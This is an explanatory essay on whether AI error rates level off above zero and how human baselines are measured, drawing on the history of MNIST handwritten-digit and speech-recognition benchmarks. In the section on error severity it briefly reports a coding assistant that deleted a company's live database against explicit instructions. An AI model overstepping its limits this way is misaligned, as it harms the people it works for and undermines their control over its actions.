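# Do AI error rates plateau above zero, and what should count as human-level reliability?

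## Error rates, floors and human baselines

AI systems that read handwriting, transcribe speech or carry out tasks on a computer make mistakes. A system's error rate is the share of a stated set of cases that it gets wrong, scored against stated answers. On many tasks, error rates have fallen a long way over the past few decades. It is less clear whether they will keep falling towards zero or stop somewhere above it, and how low they must go before a system can fairly be called as reliable as a person. The answers matter most where people use a system heavily or trust it with dangerous work. A system that handles a million cases a day with an error rate of 0.1% still makes a thousand mistakes daily.

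A plateau is a period in which the measured error rate stops falling, whatever the cause. An error floor is a level below which the error rate cannot fall unless someone changes the task, the inputs or the answer key. People often infer a floor from a plateau, and they are often wrong.

### What the number measures

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and its error rate is the expected frequency of its mistakes on future cases (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). Researchers can't observe future cases, so they estimate the rate from a test set, a finite collection of inputs with an answer key. A classifier that gets 7 of 1,000 test inputs wrong has an estimated error rate of 0.7%.

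Speech recognition needs a different error count because a transcript can have too many words or too few. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript prepared by a person. Suppose someone says "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon", which is ten words, and the system returns "the train Leeds leaves from the platform five at noon". The system has deleted "to", inserted "the" and substituted "five" for "nine", so the WER is three errors divided by ten words, or 30%.

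| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | the | train | to | Leeds | leaves | from | – | platform | nine | at | noon |
| System | the | train | – | Leeds | leaves | from | the | platform | five | at | noon |
| Error | | | deletion | | | | insertion | | substitution | | |

Three errors over ten words make a WER of 30%. Scoring software looks for the alignment of the two sentences that gives the fewest errors. A WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but do not lengthen the reference. WER also gives every word the same weight. Dropping "to" and mishearing "nine" as "five" each add ten percentage points, though only the second would make the traveller miss the train. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that researchers would generally like a measure that gives important words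 more weight but have struggled to agree on one that suits every application.

Scorers also normalise both texts before comparing them, for instance by dropping "um" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, so the choice of rules affects the score. The choice of recordings affects it far more, so speech recognition has no single error rate. Jurafsky and Martin put the error rates of the best systems of about 2023–24 at roughly 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

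A distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. It is one reason the residual failure rate, which is how often a system still fails in use after development and testing, can be well above the error rate on the test.

### Reading progress near zero

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin charted several decades of benchmark results in *performance trends in ai* and concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing, a claim she soon withdrew. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph-sorting contest, had jumped in 2012 with the arrival of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and then seemed to level off. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a chart of it must flatten as a system gets good, however fast the system is improving.

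If a system halves its error rate with every generation, from 8% to 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, its accuracy rises from 92% to 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%. The gains shrink from four points to two, one and then half a point, so progress seems to be running out even though the error rate is still halving each time. To correct for this, Constantin plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that scale every halving is a step of the same height (about 0.30 with base-10 logarithms), and an error rate that decays exponentially towards zero becomes a straight line. In a follow-up post, Constantin replotted six image benchmarks this way. All except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed continuing improvement, and the ImageNet record looked linear.

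The logarithmic scale also makes a real floor easier to see. A second system might also start at 8%, but with 1% that never goes away, so only the other seven points halve each generation. After six generations, the first system's error rate is 0.125% and the second's is about 1.11%. On a chart of accuracy, both curves flatten and end about one percentage point apart. On a logarithmic chart of error, the first system's line keeps falling steadily while the second's levels off, and the gap between them is nearly ninefold. Studies of how error falls with more data and computing power often include a constant floor like this in the curves they fit.

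A logarithmic scale is the right one for judging whether a technology is still improving, but it can badly overstate what users gain from the improvement. A simple model published in 2018 on the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker shows why. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, the average value of a decision is R − e(R − W), where e is the error rate. Each halving of e adds half as much value as the one before, so going from 8% to 4% is worth 32 times as much per decision as going from 0.25% to 0.125%. The model assumes that all wrong answers are equally harmful, which is a poor assumption where a few of the remaining errors do serious harm.

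### Why an error rate stops falling

Suppose the logarithmic plot really does go flat. Four quite different things can cause that, and they can operate together.

Some errors may be unavoidable because the inputs are ambiguous. If 80% of patients with identical scans are healthy and 20% are ill, the best answer for that scan is "healthy", which is wrong 20% of the time. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach from the input alone. With two classes, it is the average, over all inputs, of the probability of the less likely class. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) observe that the Bayes error tends to be low for everyday photographs and higher for medical images, where even trained staff disagree. They also estimated it for the task of predicting, from reviewers' scores, which papers a machine-learning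 conference would accept, and got between 6.8% and 9.6% depending on the year.

This is a true floor. No larger model or better method can get below it, though a second scan or a blood test might, because that changes the input. The floor is hard to measure. Ishida and colleagues estimated it for a set of 10,000 tiny pictures, each labelled by about 50 people, using disagreement among the labellers as a measure of ambiguity. An image-recognition model then had an error rate below the estimate, which would be impossible if the estimate were a true floor. The researchers attribute this to the labellers having seen only shrunken pictures, 32 pixels on a side, while the original answer key was based on the search terms that had found the full-size photographs. When they rescored the model against answers drawn from the labellers' own votes, its error rate was equal to the estimate or slightly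 above it. Human disagreement can therefore overestimate the floor if the labellers have less information than the answer key was based on.

The answer key may also be wrong, a problem researchers call label noise. Su (2024) points out in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* that labellers get tired or lack expertise, and that laboratory tests can be inconclusive. Even simple tests contain such errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) shows a handwritten digit labelled 8 that human checkers corrected to 9.

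For two classes the effect is easy to work out. Let e be the system's true error rate and n the share of wrong labels in the key, and assume that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The scorer records an error when the system is wrong and the key is right, which happens with probability e(1 − n), or when the system is right and the key is wrong, with probability n(1 − e). If both are wrong they agree, since there is only one wrong answer available, and the scorer records a success. Adding the two cases gives

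observed error = e + n − 2en.

With a true error rate e of 0.1% and an answer-key error rate n of 0.5%, the observed error rate is about 0.6%, and roughly five in six of the recorded mistakes come from errors in the key. If the developers halve the true error rate to 0.05%, the observed rate falls only to about 0.55%, which looks like a plateau on a chart. One can solve the formula for e, but only with a very good estimate of n. Here, estimating n at 0.55% instead of 0.5% would halve the inferred true error rate.

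Independence is also a strong assumption. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) assumes it, along with a known rate of mislabelling, and derives upper and lower bounds for when it fails. The bounds can be wide. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) considers a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5%, scored on labels of which 6% are wrong. Its measured error rate could be anywhere from 5.5%, if all its mistakes are on mislabelled messages, to 6.5%, if none are. A filter with twice the true error rate could measure between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter might get the better score. A 6% label error rate is realistic, since people asked to sort email get 3% to 7% of it wrong.

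Label noise therefore puts a floor under the measured error rate but not under the system's actual mistakes. Under independence, a flawless system scores n, and correcting the key removes this floor. A system that has learned the labellers' habits can even score below n by repeating their errors. The formal definition of the Bayes error somewhat obscures the difference between ambiguity and label noise, because it takes the labels as given and so counts random mistakes in the key as well. The two are still worth separating, because ambiguity calls for more informative inputs and label noise calls for relabelling.

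Sometimes an error rate plateaus because the current method or the available training data has reached its limit. Such a plateau is not a floor, because a better method or more data can bring the error rate down again with the same task, inputs and answer key. Constantin noted that recognition of conversational speech had been levelling off before deep neural networks arrived. While such a plateau lasts, researchers cannot tell it from a Bayes error by looking at the curve alone.

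The test may also be too small to register further gains. Ushio and colleagues cite a model with a 0.05% error rate on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, which is five errors. A system with exactly that true error rate would, by chance, make anywhere from one to ten errors on about 98 out of 100 new test sets of the same size. A successor with half the true error rate would make two or three errors on average, so a test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish the two. In speech tests, one misheard word makes errors on neighbouring words more likely, so 10,000 words provide less evidence than 10,000 independent cases. None of this limits the system itself, and a larger or harder test would show whether it was still improving.

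### Compared with whom?

A human baseline is the error rate measured for particular people doing the task under particular conditions. Human parity is the claim that a system's error rate is no higher than a human baseline on the same test. Whether a system reaches parity therefore depends a good deal on which people were tested and under what conditions.

Definitions of "human-level" often differ in which people they compare a system with. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng imagines a set of x-rays on which an untrained person errs 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. A system with a 4% error rate would beat the experienced doctor but make twice as many mistakes as the team. Ng would use the team's 2% as an estimate of the lowest possible error rate, because the lowest possible rate can't be higher than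 one people have already achieved. In his lecture *understanding human level performance*, he says that beating a single doctor may be the appropriate standard when the aim is to justify deploying a system.

Human error rates also depend on effort and context. The best-known human result on ImageNet, a 5.1% error rate, comes from the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. Few people practise the task, so nobody knows how well highly talented and trained people could do, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* points out. AI Impacts also describes a separate human measurement with no time limit, in which the time spent improving guesses depended on patience. A human baseline is hard to interpret without details of the participants and the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical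 and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

Measured human accuracy also depends on the answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the same participants judging the same images were right about 60% of the time according to a dataset's original labels and about 79% of the time according to an independent radiologist standard. The benefit of AI assistance looked strong under the original labels, but under the independent standard, after adjustment for the order of the sessions, chance could explain it.

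When people wrote the answer key, a human "error" may only be a disagreement with another human. If two people each err independently on 1% of two-class cases, scoring one against the other gives an error rate of 1.98%, by the formula above. A system with a tenth of their true error rate scores about 1.1% against the same key, so it appears to make a little over half as many mistakes as a person, rather than a tenth as many. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng advises teams in this position to treat a poor human score as a sign that the labels need redefining, and not simply as a target to beat.

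A system can also lower its error rate by declining to answer uncertain cases, which is called selective prediction. If it errs on 20 of 1,000 cases and can decline 100 that include 15 of those errors, it makes 5 errors on the 900 it answers, and its error rate drops from 2% to under 0.6%. This is often a sensible way to run a system, provided someone competent takes the declined cases. But comparing the 0.6% with the error rate of people who had to answer all 1,000 would overstate the system's reliability relative to theirs.

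Even a fair comparison of average error rates leaves out how severe the errors are. Suppose a person and a system both err on 1% of cases. Each of the person's errors does one unit of damage. Of every 100 errors the system makes, 99 do one unit of damage and one does 10,000, so its expected damage is about a hundred times greater. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as give answers, to have mostly benign failures and some catastrophic ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. A plain success rate counts that deletion the same as a formatting slip. Rabanser and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They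 keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average well.

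## Handwritten digits, 1989 to 2021

Recognising handwritten digits is a small task, since every image shows one of ten characters, and it has one of the longest error records in machine learning. On MNIST, the best-known test, the lowest error rate fell from 0.7% in 1995 to 0.09% in 2020. The human error rate on the same digits is much less certain, though a few volunteers could measure it in a few afternoons.

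### Postal digits and the people who read them

Around 1989, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories tested their recognisers on 1,200 digits that twelve cooperative friends had written, each in its own box. Accuracy soon passed 99%, and the group dropped the collection as too easy, according to *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995). To get more realistic data, they obtained digits from handwritten zip codes on US mail, 7,064 for training and 2,007 for testing.

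The program that cut the zip codes into single digits sometimes cut badly, leaving stray ink in some images and removing an essential stroke from others. A vertical fragment of a 7, for instance, looks like a 1 but is labelled 7. Damaged digits made up about 2% of the test set. The group removed the worst examples from the training data. To stay objective, it kept the damaged digits in the test set, knowing that they limited the accuracy any system could reach. Better cutting would have raised that limit without any change to the recognisers.

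The test was also small. As error rates approached 3%, or about 60 wrong digits, the group became uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty. The usual 95% margin for an error rate e on n cases is about 2√(e(1 − e)/n), which here is 0.76 percentage points, so the true rate could have been from about 2.2% to 3.8%. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker, 1993) reported an error rate of 3.3% for the group's best neural network and 2.6% for a new method, tangent distance, which compares images while allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes in stroke thickness. The two results differ by about 14 digits.

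Two members of the group also labelled the test set by hand, each with an error rate of 2.5%. They disagreed with each other on 2.5% of the digits too. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on nearly 5%. For all three rates to be equal, at least half of each person's mistakes must have been on images that the other person also got wrong. Most of the errors therefore probably came from the images or their labels rather than from lapses of attention. A refined version of tangent distance reached 2.4%, so by 1993 a machine had a slightly lower measured error rate than people on this test. The comparison is weak evidence of skill at reading, because the damaged digits alone could account for most of both figures.

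Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, tried to establish the human error rate on these digits. They traced a figure of 2.5% to an internal AT&T report from 1991, but neither of its authors could produce a copy. The report may describe the same measurement that Simard and colleagues mention, since the laboratory, test set and number all match. If so, the published account of that measurement is a couple of sentences long.

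A second study, by Dong and colleagues in 2002, had found an error rate of 1.51%. Its four participants read printed sheets of about 120 digits each and wrote their answers on the paper, and someone then typed the answers into a spreadsheet. Chaaban and Scheessele object that participants could compare a difficult digit with others on the sheet, and that the typist also had to read handwritten digits, the task being studied. Only the first objection easily explains a low figure, because mistakes by the typist would usually add errors. People also compare digits with their neighbours whenever they read a page, so 1.51% may be a reasonable figure for a slightly different task.

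In their own experiment, four students classified all 2,007 digits one at a time on a screen, in random order, over three sessions of about an hour. They had to choose an answer even when a digit was ambiguous. Their average error rate was 2.57%. Four labels in the test set appeared to be wrong, and every student had contradicted all four. Without those images, three students had error rates of 2.15% and the fourth 3.05%, for an average of 2.37%. The fourth student therefore raised the average by about as much as the four apparently wrong labels had. The students saw the same 16-by-16-pixel images that the machines classified, and someone holding the original envelope might well have done better.

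### Census workers and students

In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Census Bureau ran a competition to test how well machines could read single handwritten characters. Twenty-six organisations submitted results from more than 40 systems. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports digit error rates from 1.56% to about 21%, with roughly half the systems under 5%.

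Census field workers had written the training digits, and the 58,646 test digits came from high-school students who filled in the forms as a short class exercise. LeCun and colleagues, whose laboratory took part, call the students "uncooperative". The distribution shift was large. Many competitors had measured error rates under 1% on digits held back from the training set and were upset to do much worse on the test. The winner had trained its system on a much bigger collection of its own, so the mismatch did not affect it, according to Simard and colleagues. The next-best entry had an error rate of 3.16%, about twice the winner's.

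The conference report also mentions a person who read about 98.5% of the test digits correctly, and concludes that machines seemed to be approaching human performance on isolated digits. Four months later, Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, published details that make this conclusion look much too favorable to the machines. Geist had classified the first 10,000 test digits himself and had an error rate of 1.57%, almost exactly the winning machine's 1.56%. But he typed a question mark whenever a digit seemed ambiguous, and each question mark counted as an error. Of his 157 errors, 122 were question marks and only 35 were misreadings.

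He would have got about 12 of the 122 right by guessing at random, and perhaps as many as 61 by guessing between the two most likely digits. Geist and Wilkinson therefore estimate that his error rate would have been between 0.96% and 1.45% if he had answered everything, or lower if he could tell which reading was more likely. On the digits he did answer, it was 0.35%. Every machine that declined the same share of digits had an error rate more than four times as high. The winning system was unusually poor at selective prediction. Its error rate barely fell as it declined more digits, because its confidence scores barely distinguished its mistakes from its correct answers.

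Geist and Wilkinson acknowledge that one person's results on one test are weak evidence. Their ideal system reads every unambiguous digit correctly and gives the most probable answer for the rest, which amounts to reaching the Bayes error. They see no reason to expect people to do this, and they don't treat the human error rate as the lowest possible.

### MNIST from 8.4% to 0.09%

The mismatch between the NIST training and test digits complicated research, because many learning methods assume that both come from the same source. The Bell Labs group mixed them to create MNIST, short for "modified NIST". It put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then added census workers' digits to bring each set to 60,000. The researchers used only 10,000 of the test digits in their experiments, and those became the standard test.

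In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) later traced these 10,000 MNIST test digits to their writers. Students wrote 5,001 of them, and just 48 census employees wrote the other 4,999, so neatly that few errors occur on them. A system with a 0.7% error rate overall may therefore be wrong on as many as 1.4% of the students' digits.

LeCun and colleagues compared several methods on the new test. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values for each possible digit, had an error rate of 8.4%. Matching each image to the most similar stored examples gave 2.4%. LeNet 4, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image), reached 1.1%, and the larger LeNet 5 reached 0.9%. The best result was 0.7%, from a committee of three LeNet 4 networks in which the later members trained on digits that were difficult for the earlier ones. All these figures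 come from one paper, so the gap between 8.4% and 0.7% reflects different methods, not a trend over time.

The same researchers measured how many digits each system had to decline to bring its error rate on the rest down to 0.5%, which they say matters more than the raw error rate in many applications. The committee had to decline 0.5% of the digits, LeNet 4 1.8%, and the method that relies on similar stored examples 8.1%. LeNet 4 made about 110 errors on the full test. After it declined 180 digits, about 49 errors remained among the other 9,820, so it would have got only about a third of the declined digits wrong. For the stored-example method, the share was about a quarter. Two variants of LeNet 4 with a different final stage had the same 1.1% raw error rate but needed to decline only 1.4% and 1.6%.

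By 2006 the best single system had an error rate of 0.42%. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2006) compared the mistakes of four leading systems with error rates between 0.42% and 0.63%. Only eight digits were misread by all four, and a majority vote among the systems would have had an error rate of 0.35%, which suggests that most of each system's mistakes came from its method rather than from the images. Some digits looked ambiguous to Keysers, such as 3s that could be 5s and 4s that could be 9s, so he concluded that the Bayes error was above zero. The eight shared errors are only a rough guide to its size, because any system can get an ambiguous digit right by luck.

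Keysers also had doubts about the record itself. MNIST has no separate set of digits for choosing a system's settings, so researchers could try many versions on the test digits and report the best. He thought further improvement might be largely due to chance and over-adaptation to the test. The record then fell by almost three quarters. Deng (2012), in the column *Best of the Web*, gives a record of 0.27% for a committee of convolutional networks. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) cites a result of 0.21% from 2013, and *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.09%.

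| Year | System | Error rate | Wrong out of 10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Linear classifier | 8.4% | 840 | LeCun and colleagues |
| 1995 | Committee of three LeNet 4 networks | 0.7% | 70 | LeCun and colleagues |
| 2003 | Convolutional network with distorted training images | 0.42% | 42 | Keysers |
| 2006 | Hypothetical vote of four systems | 0.35% | 35 | Keysers |
| 2011 | Committee of convolutional networks | 0.27% | 27 | Deng |
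| 2013 | Ensemble with rotated and rescaled training images | 0.21% | 21 | Sabour and colleagues |
| 2020 | Best-case ensemble of convolutional networks | 0.09% | 9 | An and colleagues |

Much of the improvement came from extra training data, which researchers made by shifting, rotating and warping the digits they already had. They could make as many digits as they liked, and an old rule of thumb held that ten times the data roughly halves the error rate. Deng reports that a single large network had an error rate of 0.35% with the distorted digits and 0.53% without them.

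The last entry in the table, 0.09%, is a genuine score but a poor estimate of how often the system would misread new digits, because An and colleagues used the test digits to choose the system. They trained 90 networks, 30 of each of three designs, and a typical single network had an error rate of about 0.3%. When they combined the votes of nine networks picked at random, three of each design, the error rate averaged 0.19%. To get 0.09%, they ranked the ensembles by their scores on the test digits, kept the ten best of each design, and reported the best combination of those. They present this figure as a best case.

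MNIST was the one possible exception to continuing improvement in Constantin's replotted image benchmarks, and whether it was an exception depends on which figure is used as the last point. With 0.09%, the error rate halved about three times between 1995 and 2020 and was still falling at the end. With 0.19%, it had hardly moved since 2013, when it was 0.21%, though the 2013 figure may also be a best case.

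### The human figure of 0.2%

LeCun and colleagues compare their results with "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%". They do not say whether anyone read the digits to produce this estimate or, if so, who did and how many they read. Keysers repeats the figure and notes that nobody had determined it for the whole test set. He credits it to Simard and colleagues, whose paper is older than MNIST and whose text gives a human error rate only for the postal digits. Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer (2023), in *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier*, write that the human error rate on MNIST "is measured to around 0.2%", but they cite LeCun and colleagues, who called the figure an estimate and reported no measurement.

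Geist's results allow a rough check, since half of the MNIST test digits come from the same group of students whose writing he read. If he had made no mistakes on the census workers' half, his error rate on a mixture like MNIST would be half of his NIST figure, or about 0.8% with question marks counted as errors and 0.5% to 0.7% with guesses. It would be just under 0.2% only if he could leave out the digits he found ambiguous. This is a rough estimate for one reader, who did not see the rescaled images used in MNIST, but it suggests that 0.2% is too low for a person who has to label every digit.

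Setterqvist and colleagues also tested themselves on EMNIST, a larger collection from the same NIST source with 40,000 test digits. After a few days of practice, their error rate was above 1.5%, compared with 0.42% for their program and 0.32% for a more elaborate version. They don't report how many digits they read, so their human error rate is hardly better documented than the others.

The date when machines matched people on MNIST varies by almost two decades, depending on which human error rate is used. If people misread 0.2% of the digits, machines matched them in about 2013, but if people misread between 0.5% and 0.7%, it happened between 1995 and 2003. The published comparison at that time still showed machines well behind.

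### The lost test digits

The Bell Labs group prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 later disappeared. Yadav and Bottou set out to rebuild the test set from the original NIST images. The published description of the processing was incomplete, so they adjusted their own procedure until its output matched the known MNIST training images almost pixel for pixel. To check the result, they trained a version of LeNet 5, which misclassified 0.82% of the official 10,000 test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions of the same digits.

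On the 50,000 recovered digits, the same network had an error rate of 1.08%, about a third higher. The best model in the study went from 0.24% to 0.32%. Models generally did slightly worse on the recovered digits than on the official ones.

Yadav and Bottou attribute this to 25 years of repeated use. Researchers keep the designs that score well on the official digits, so the designs come to suit those particular digits. That is probably part of the explanation, but the official digits may also have been slightly easier from the start. One of the simplest methods in the study, which labels a digit by its three most similar training examples, has almost nothing that anyone could have tuned to the test, yet its error rate rose from 2.95% to 3.19%. That rise of 0.24 percentage points is nearly the same as LeNet 5's 0.26. The margins of error for LeNet 5's two results also overlap slightly.

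Whatever the cause, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best model on the old digits was also the best on the new ones. Yadav and Bottou explain this by the fact that all the models face the same images. Suppose system A alone misreads a of the digits, and system B alone misreads b of them. A is worse than B, with about 95% confidence, if

a − b ≥ 1.7√(a + b).

In their example, A makes 200 errors and B makes 170, with a = 40 and b = 10. The difference of 30 is far above the required 12, even though the two systems' separate margins of error overlap. An old test set can therefore still rank systems correctly long after its error rates have become too optimistic.

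### Nine errors and fifteen doubtful labels

The remaining problem is errors in the answer key. The organisers of the NIST competition labelled the test digits with help from their own recognition software and had a person check every label, but some mistakes got through. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a simple network to find the 100 MNIST test labels that looked most suspicious, and showed each image to five online workers. For 85 of the images, at least three workers agreed with the original label. Of the other 15, a majority preferred the network's suggestion in ten cases, a majority thought neither label was right in three, and there was no majority in two.

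Fifteen labels are 0.15% of the test set, the lowest rate among the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues examined. The count is uncertain. The workers only checked labels that the network had flagged, so there could be more than 15 errors. The workers could also be mistaken, and Northcutt and colleagues admit that even a unanimous correction is occasionally wrong.

Even so, the 15 doubtful digits outnumber the record system's nine errors, so that system must agree with the key on at least six of them, and on at least one of the ten where most workers preferred a different answer. A careful human reader who saw those ten digits as the workers did would be marked wrong on all ten, and so score worse than the record system without misreading anything. A machine can legitimately match a doubtful label if the label is right after all, or if the machine has learned a pattern in how the labellers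 treated odd shapes. Selection on test scores is another likely reason, because it favours networks that happen to agree with the key, even where the key is wrong.

A system that set a new record of five errors would have to agree with the key on at least ten of the 15 doubtful digits. The improvement might not be statistically clear either. If the new system corrected four of the old one's nine errors and made no new ones, it would just pass the test above, but the formula is unreliable for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives a 1 in 16 chance of a result that lopsided between equally good systems. If it corrected six errors and made two new ones, it would fail. A further gain on the official 10,000 digits could therefore come from better reading, luck, or closer agreement with a faulty key, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. There is more room for measurable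 improvement on the 50,000 recovered digits. The best model that Yadav and Bottou tested got about 160 of them wrong, which is enough to show real progress if someone checks the labels first.

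## Speech recognition, 1988 to 2012: decline, plateau and recovery

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded much of the research on speech recognition. An outside laboratory, NIST, chose the test recordings and scored the transcripts, whereas researchers working on handwritten digits mostly scored their own systems, though NIST had also run the 1992 digit competition. Error rates in speech recognition fell steeply during the 1990s, then seemed to level off at several times the human rate. In 2010 a much-discussed article declared the field dead. A year later, a new kind of acoustic model cut errors by a third on a standard test of telephone speech.

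### A harder test each time

Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes the tests of June 1988, which used the same recordings for systems trained on the speaker's own voice and systems that were not. Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, give a rule of thumb that systems make about four times as many errors on unfamiliar voices, for the same amount of training speech.

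An early standard task was Resource Management, in which people read out queries to a naval database, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years. The evaluations then moved to harder material, first sentences from business newspapers, which volunteers read aloud with no limit on the vocabulary, and then radio and television news. NIST's *1999 Broadcast News Recognition Evaluation* describes news broadcasts as difficult because of spontaneous speech, non-native speakers and background noise. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on set topics, was the hardest. Speech Technology's *Whats New in Government sponsored Speech Recognition Research* still put the error rate for telephone conversation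 at 25–30% in 2002.

| Task | Best error rates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management (read queries) | about 20% in the late 1980s, 3.6% in 1991 | Lippmann |
| Business news (read sentences, good microphone) | 6.6% in 1995 | Lippmann |
| Broadcast news | 16.2% in 1997, 13.5% in 1998 | Pallett and colleagues |
| Telephone conversation | about 67% in 1994, about 40% in 1996, 25–30% in 2002 | Lippmann; Speech Technology |

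The broadcast figures come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). The error rate falls on every task that has more than one result. From one task to the next, the last reported error rate rises from 3.6% in 1991 to 6.6%, 13.5% and finally 25–30% in 2002, but only because the tests got harder.

Lippmann reports an experiment by Mitch Weintraub that shows how much harder conversation is to recognise than read speech. Weintraub recorded people in spontaneous conversation and then had them read out transcripts of what they had said. The same recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings. The predictability of the words also affects the error rate. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes a recogniser that had a 69.2% error rate on newspaper sentences when it treated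 all 5,000 words in its vocabulary as equally likely. Statistics on three-word sequences reduced its uncertainty to the equivalent of about 58 equally likely words, and the error rate became low.

### People and machines in 1997

Lippmann collected the lowest published error rates for people and for machines on six collections of speech. The ratios below follow from those figures.

| Test | People | Machine | Ratio |
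|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (share of strings with any error) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Resource Management | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
| Business news, good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | about 24% | 30 |
| Newspaper sentences in loud car noise | about 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Telephone conversation | 4% | 43% | 11 |
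| Spotting 20 keywords in telephone calls (share missed) | 7.4% | 31.1% | 4 |

Each machine figure comes from whichever system did best on that collection, so the machine results as a group are better than any single system achieved. Some of the human figures are also too favorable. The 0.009% for digits comes from three listeners who heard clear recordings of only the 70 utterances that somebody had misheard in a degraded version. It was calculated as if they would have made no mistakes on the other 25,000 or so. On the degraded recordings, the human error rate was 0.105%, about a seventh of the machine's. The Resource Management figure comes from one listener who missed three words out of 2,561, too few errors to estimate the ratio of machine to human error rates even to within a factor of two.

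The human figure for business news is a majority vote among three listeners, which removes errors caused by lapses of attention. Averaged over all microphones, the error rate was 1.9% for individual listeners and 0.5% for the three-listener votes. If the same proportion held for the good microphone, the machine made about four times as many errors as an individual listener, rather than 17 times as many. *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) reports a similar gap on newspaper sentences, with average error rates of 2.6% for native listeners and 12.6% for machines. One system built for American speech had an error rate of 5.2% on the American half of those sentences, twice the human average.

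People who transcribe in a hurry make many more errors. NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives a word error rate of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in a collection of news broadcasts. NIST warns that results on that collection are not directly comparable with its broadcast benchmark, but the machines' 13.5% error rate in 1998 was clearly much closer to that of working captioners than to that of a committee that could replay each sentence. The 4% error rate for telephone conversation, which researchers later disputed, comes from transcribers.

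Still, people did better in every comparison, and some of Lippmann's evidence suggests why. Listeners who heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" got 2% of the inserted words wrong, although the context could not help them. The closest machine result was a 17% error rate, on Resource Management with no grammar to limit the next word. In the keyword test, listeners who heard a clip with almost no surrounding speech still reduced the share of missed keywords from 31.1% to 12.8%. Lippmann concluded that recognisers were bad at identifying sounds and relied heavily on grammar to compensate. He also saw weaknesses in their models of word sequences, since people were much better at guessing the next word.

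### Whether small improvements would be enough

Researchers had already argued about this gap at a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in the early 1990s. Both main speakers and many participants believed that the best systems had only about ten times the human error rate, and that human-level systems would work much like existing ones.

Existing recognisers used hidden Markov models. As Makhoul and Schwartz explain, such a model represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. Every 10 milliseconds the recogniser measures the sound's spectrum, which is its energy at each frequency. Each state has its own probability of producing any given spectrum. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser can measure only the sound. It searches for the sequence of states, and therefore of words, that most probably produced the recording, taking into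 account which words tend to follow which.

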